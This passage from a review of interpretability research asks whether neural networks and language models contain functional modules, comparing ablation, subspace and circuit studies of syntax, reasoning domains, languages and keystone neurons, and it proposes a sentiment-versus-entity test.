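The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended drops are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. If damage reduced each task to guessing, which gives 50 per cent accuracy with two possible answers, and spared the other task completely, the index would still be only 0.37, so 0.28 is a stronger result than it may sound. Removing the residual harmed both tasks about equally, so it clearly matters as well.

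The index was close to zero at the unit and orthogonal levels. The researchers also found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal and another that predicted the colour signal, each accounting for more than three-quarters of the variation. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information was easy to read along these directions, but the network's behaviour depended instead on subspaces of about 15 dimensions.

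A second experiment used networks that had learned 11 tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The results depended on the function each unit applied to its input. One version used softplus, which never gives a negative output, and the other used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

| Network | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
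|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, and removing selected units produced a double dissociation. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent were specialised, and removing them did so much unintended damage that the index was zero. A trained search for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. However, the two tasks were clearly separable when the researchers rotated the space, and more so when they also skewed it.

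The softplus index is slightly lower at the linear level than at the orthogonal level, even though every rotation is a linear map. The search for Q does not always find the best map, so a low index is only weak evidence that no separation exists.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models. They trained Q on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. The goal was to place each sentence near its paraphrase in the meaning subspace and near its grammatical match in the syntax subspace.

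They then tested whether each subspace could find the right match among 71 candidates. In the syntax test, one candidate had the same structure as the original sentence and the other 70 were paraphrases. Selectivity for syntax was

(accuracy of syntax subspace − accuracy of meaning subspace) / accuracy of syntax subspace,

and the researchers calculated selectivity for meaning in the same way. The table shows the results when only the nearest candidate counted.

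| Model | Selectivity for | Reordering | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Rotating the space made a large difference in all three models. However, selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the subspaces succeeded. Accuracies of 80 and 5 per cent give the same selectivity, 0.94, as accuracies of 16 and 1 per cent.

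These results come from retrieval rather than from measuring how damage changes the model's behaviour. They show that the subspaces contain different information, which supports the premise about selective response, but not that the model depends on either subspace or that removing one would leave the other function intact. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose behavioural tests as a next step.

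The activations were also averages of the hidden state over all the tokens in a sentence. The researchers calculated these averages after the model had run, so the model never used them. The reordering test applied to coordinates of the hidden state, not to MLP neurons, so its poor results don't rule out separate groups of neurons for syntax and meaning.

The labels "syntax" and "meaning" may also overstate what the subspaces represent. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words, which would help a subspace that tracked vocabulary to match them. Their examples of grammatical matches share words too. Sentences about whales, dolphins and birds all contain "through", "their" and "when" in the same order, so the syntax subspace could rely partly on these words.

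### Whether a flexible map finds modules anywhere

For a network with 256 units, Q contains 65,536 numbers, so training it might create a separation that has little to do with how the network works. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

In the motion and colour networks, each trained map was compared with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index was 0.26 for the trained maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. This rules out the idea that any sufficiently distorted space would produce a high index, but it is a weak test because the random maps were not trained to separate anything. Maps trained on shuffled answers are a fairer comparison, since they were equally flexible and trained in the same way, and their average index was only 0.01.

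The researchers also tried to separate tasks that share most of their computation. In one pair, both tasks required reporting the stronger of two stimuli, but one added a delay before the report, so removing what one task needs should harm the other. The best index for this pair across all the settings they tried was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. The results were almost the same for a pair in which one task added a signal about which stimuli to compare.

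An image classifier gave a similar result. The method could separate an image's content from its artistic style, but not when the researchers assigned the labels at random. It also failed to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category. This failure was correct, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the category.

These controls answer the simplest form of the objection, since the method often fails when it should. They are less informative about functions that a network could keep separate but doesn't. They also cover only recurrent networks and an image classifier. The objection is most serious for the language models, where a map only has to sort sentences to succeed.

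Being able to separate two kinds of information in a language model is a fairly weak criterion for modularity. If sentiment and grammatical number lie along different directions, some invertible map will give each its own axis, whether or not the model uses either. A behavioural test would be to remove the sentiment direction at every token while the model runs, then do the same with a direction for number in a separate run. If removing the sentiment direction harmed judgements of reviews but not the choice between "is" and "are", and removing the number direction did the reverse, the model would have separable subspaces for the two functions, even if every neuron contributed to both.

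## Evidence that language models divide into modules

Han and colleagues used ordinary MLP neurons, rather than subspaces, to look for double dissociations across their 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their results are probably the best evidence that language models contain functional modules.

Earlier researchers often looked for modules in the weights. One method trains a mask that keeps the weights a task needs and sets the rest to zero. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), engineers developed these masks to make networks more efficient, and Csordás and colleagues used them in 2021 to look for modules. Another method groups neurons by the strength of their connections, then tests whether each group has its own function. Zeroing weights, like zeroing activations,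 can put a network in an unnatural state, and Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of activation patching for weights.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues based their four domains on networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. The language tasks cover grammar and word meanings, and the formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float, and the social tasks include inferring how someone feels.

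Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each task. This gave 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both of their lists of top neurons, divided by the number on at least one list. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random lists would share only about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. But two tasks in the same domain still share less than a quarter of their top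 neurons.

The researchers then disrupted each task's neurons while the model performed each of the other tasks, replacing the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons disrupted: fall on other tasks in the domain | Own neurons disrupted: fall in other domains | Other domains' neurons disrupted: fall in this domain |
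|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations, which raises the overall average. If each domain counted equally, the average fall would be 19.1 points. Language is the most clearly separate domain. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain effects was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). This result matters for sentiment because the study's three emotion tasks are in the social reasoning domain.

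The type of ablation also makes a large difference, because swapped values push the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers compared swapping with mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The first number in each cell is the fall on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the fall on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Swapped values | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 |
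| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 |

Mean ablation produces the same pattern, but the drops are much smaller. These neurons can evidently change the model's answers, yet the model usually performs almost as well without the information they carry, perhaps because of redundancy or self-repair. A drop of less than two points is weak evidence that physical or social reasoning depends on these neurons.

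The domains also become less distinct as more neurons are included. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Disrupting that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. The specialisation is therefore concentrated in a small number of highly influential neurons.

### Whether wording or format could explain the groups

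Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary as well as a type of reasoning. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for example, and social tasks mention people and feelings. To test whether shared vocabulary could explain the groups, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small. The model got both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent in the other domains. Those scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

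In GPT-2, the neurons for language were separate from those for the other domains, but there was little sign that the three kinds of reasoning had their own groups of neurons. The researchers argue that if shared vocabulary were enough to produce these groups, GPT-2 would have them too, since it can represent the meanings of the words.

The lack of groups in GPT-2 does not rule out shared vocabulary or format as the cause of the groups in the larger models. Attribution patching depends on the model responding differently to the two versions of a problem, and GPT-2 mostly did not, so the method might have missed any groups it had.

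The second control is more convincing. The researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were and compared these groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This extra overlap was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after adjusting for three of the measures, but only 0.14 after adjusting for the fourth, which compares whole sentences. Similarity in the prompts' meaning could therefore explain a substantial part of the grouping.

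Neither control rules out an effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which the model sees two labelled examples and labels a third. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so a set of neurons for grammatical number could produce much of the overlap between the language tasks without being a module for language in general.

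The researchers also measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, where neurons that affect the answer's wording are likely to matter. Many arithmetic and code problems have numbers as answers, so they could share neurons that make one number more likely than another. But the models also used many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems in digits and in words, which is hard to explain by format alone. A stricter test would use one template and one set of answer options for tasks from all four domains.

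### Language and reasoning

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and looked for hidden-state coordinates with consistently higher values on the sentences. They then zeroed the top 1 per cent of these coordinates in 10 of the models. Mistral 7B, which had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", then repeated the word "fool". Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates left its continuation unchanged.

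Performance on grammar tests fell sharply across the 10 models, and performance on sentiment classification fell much more than on two tests of inference. But these results are not a double dissociation, because a model that can't understand its prompt will fail any task presented in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate language from other abilities.

The researchers used the same approach to look for reasoning and social coordinates. They compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic to find the reasoning coordinates, and on stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to find the social ones. Ablation gave evidence of specialised reasoning coordinates in only three of 10 models, and of specialised social coordinates in four.

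Hanna and colleagues suggest that the language coordinates may just be outliers, whose values can be up to 20 times larger than those of other coordinates in the same layer. Even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. They argue that a search for large differences in activation is likely to select outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues' method weakens this objection, because they ranked coordinates with a t-test, which divides each difference by its variability. Multiplying a coordinate's values by 20 would therefore not change its rank. But if the search selected any outliers for other reasons, zeroing them could still cause general damage to the model.

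Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks, such as choosing the right verb, concern the form of language. Their five functional tasks, such as keeping track of objects or recalling a country's capital, use language for something else. For each task, they found a circuit, a small set of connections that retained at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the activations of all other connections with those from an altered prompt.

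The circuits were compared by how many connections two circuits shared, and by how much of the model's performance on one task could be reproduced using the circuit for another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 15% | 11% |
| Both functional | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on the direction |

The circuits for the two kinds of task hardly divide when compared by overlap. They divide more clearly when compared by performance, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up together. Even so, the circuit for one formal task typically reproduced only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, so there is no sign of a shared module that accounts for most of the model's performance on formal tasks.

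The results also suggest that a model uses different components to recall facts about a named place and to copy a person's name, so named entities don't seem to have a single module. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 43 per cent, and these two tasks formed their own group. The name-copying task was grouped with tasks such as remembering which box contains an apple.

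Han and colleagues found much sharper divisions than Hanna and colleagues, partly because they used larger models and different components. The number of components selected probably matters too. In Han and colleagues' data, overlap within domains was 4.3 times overlap across domains for the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent, which is about the ratio for Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks. A circuit that must preserve 85 per cent of a model's performance will include many supporting components that a list of the most influential neurons leaves out.

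### Languages and academic subjects

Even if a probe can identify a text's domain, the model may have no separate neurons for that domain. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, tested this in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four academic subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities, and then compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

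A neuron's score for a domain was its average activation on that domain, ignoring the sign, divided by the sum of its averages on all four domains. A neuron equally active on all four would score 25 per cent on each. A probe could identify the subject more than 85 per cent of the time, but none of the 939,008 neurons scored above 60 per cent for any subject. For languages and code, 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons scored above 60 per cent.

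The researchers then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons that most favoured each domain, and subtracted the effect of zeroing random neurons. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58, so the model typically gave the right token a probability several thousand times lower. The error on English rose by only 0.013.

Armstrong and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons for an academic subject did up to 2.4 times as much harm to that subject as to the others, on average, although they describe the damage as flat. This ratio is close to 2.1, the lower of Han and colleagues' two ratios for social reasoning, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by activation, and they acknowledge that a method based on each neuron's contribution to the output might find others.

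Functional modules may also not match academic subjects, since questions about physics and history can both require the model to recall a fact and choose an option. Code and mathematics look different but seem to share a function. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code rely on many of the same neurons.

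Other attempts to find language-specific neurons have been less successful. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested neurons in LLaMA2-7B that an earlier method had selected because they fired mainly on one language. Masking the English neurons lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.79 to 45.76 per cent, whereas masking random neurons lowered it to 42.49 per cent. Le and Li then selected neurons by estimated contribution to the output, with mixed results.

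| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

These tests offer four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Masking the Vietnamese neurons therefore removed all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, but it also removed two-thirds of its advantage in Chinese and half in English. Masking the Chinese neurons harmed performance in Chinese less than masking random neurons did, which contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method consistently beats random selection.

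The two studies may differ because they measured different things. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the next token of Chinese text, and found most of the Chinese neurons in the final layers, where the model selects that token. A model without these neurons might be unable to write Chinese but still understand a question in Chinese and choose an option.

### Components that every task needs

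Some parts of a model matter for almost everything it does. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention heads. They call a small set of these neurons "keystone neurons" because removing the set makes the model fail.

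In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072 per cent of the total, reduced the scores on all four of the study's benchmarks to zero. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered the scores by at most about two points. Holding the keystone neurons at their average activations also reduced every score to zero, so the model needs their exact values at each token.

Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks, but the damaged model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while Llama's rose from 11.8 to 522. Qwen's zero scores may therefore partly reflect an inability to produce answers in the required form.

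If a group of supposed sentiment neurons included several keystone neurons, only a test on unrelated tasks would reveal the mistake.

Han and colleagues' results may leave out keystone neurons. Comparing two versions of a problem finds neurons that help determine which answer is right, but can miss the ones that both answers depend on.

Hanna and colleagues' circuits include more of these common components, because each circuit has to form a complete path from the prompt to the answer. Every circuit included all the model's MLP layers, and removing the connections common to all tasks reduced the circuits to half their size or less. Specialised neurons can still form a module if they depend on common components. One module can fail while another keeps working, although both would fail without the components they share.

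### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into experts by design, but Han and colleagues note that the division is mainly for efficiency, so the experts need not correspond to functions such as arithmetic or sentiment.

A model divided into experts can still fail broadly when a small fraction of its neurons is disabled. Ji and colleagues zeroed 11,483 keystone neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, or 0.12 per cent of the total, and all four scores fell to zero. But some of these neurons may be in the attention layers, which every token passes through, so the result doesn't show that the experts lack separate functions.

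Ji and colleagues cite reports of specialised experts in the earlier designs GShard, Switch Transformers and ST-MoE. However, the router can make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are.

Researchers can also train experts to specialise. According to Han and colleagues, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) reports that encouraging brain-like specialisation preserved reasoning performance and made models easier to interpret and steer. This shows that such a division can work, but not that experts develop it without encouragement. To test whether an ordinary expert is a module for code, researchers could disable it, let the router choose among the remaining experts, and check whether performance falls on code but not on other tasks.

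### A test of sentiment against named entities

None of these experiments compares sentiment with named entities. Han and colleagues included emotion tasks but no tasks on facts about named entities, while Hanna and colleagues included tasks on capital cities and name copying but none on sentiment.

Such a test would also help decide between two explanations of why modules form. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference when a model has to do several kinds of processing at once. Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons develop only where the training data is divided, as it is between Chinese and English. Names and sentiment often occur in the same sentence, so only the first explanation predicts separate neurons for them.

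The experiment could test both functions on the same short texts, such as "Marta stayed in Paris. The hotel was wonderful." One question would be whether Marta was pleased or disappointed, and the other whether she was in France or Italy. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change only the first answer, and replacing "Paris" with "Rome" would change only the second. The model would answer both questions with A or B, so a neuron that only helps to write "France" could not be mistaken for an entity neuron.

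The researchers would use half of the texts to select neurons for each function. On the other half, they would set one group at a time to its average activations. These made-up results show what a double dissociation would look like:

| Neurons removed | Sentiment | Country | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Sentiment group | 68% | 94% | 97% |
| Entity group | 93% | 62% | 96% |
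| Matched random group | 94% | 94% | 96% |

The agreement task would reveal the kind of general damage that keystone neurons cause. The researchers should also test the sentiment and entity groups on different material, such as film reviews and facts about people, because neurons that matter only for hotels in cities would not form a module for sentiment or entities. Name copying would need its own test, since it seems to rely on different components from factual recall.

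If removing either group of neurons harmed both tasks, the two functions might still occupy separate subspaces, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment, removing directions instead.
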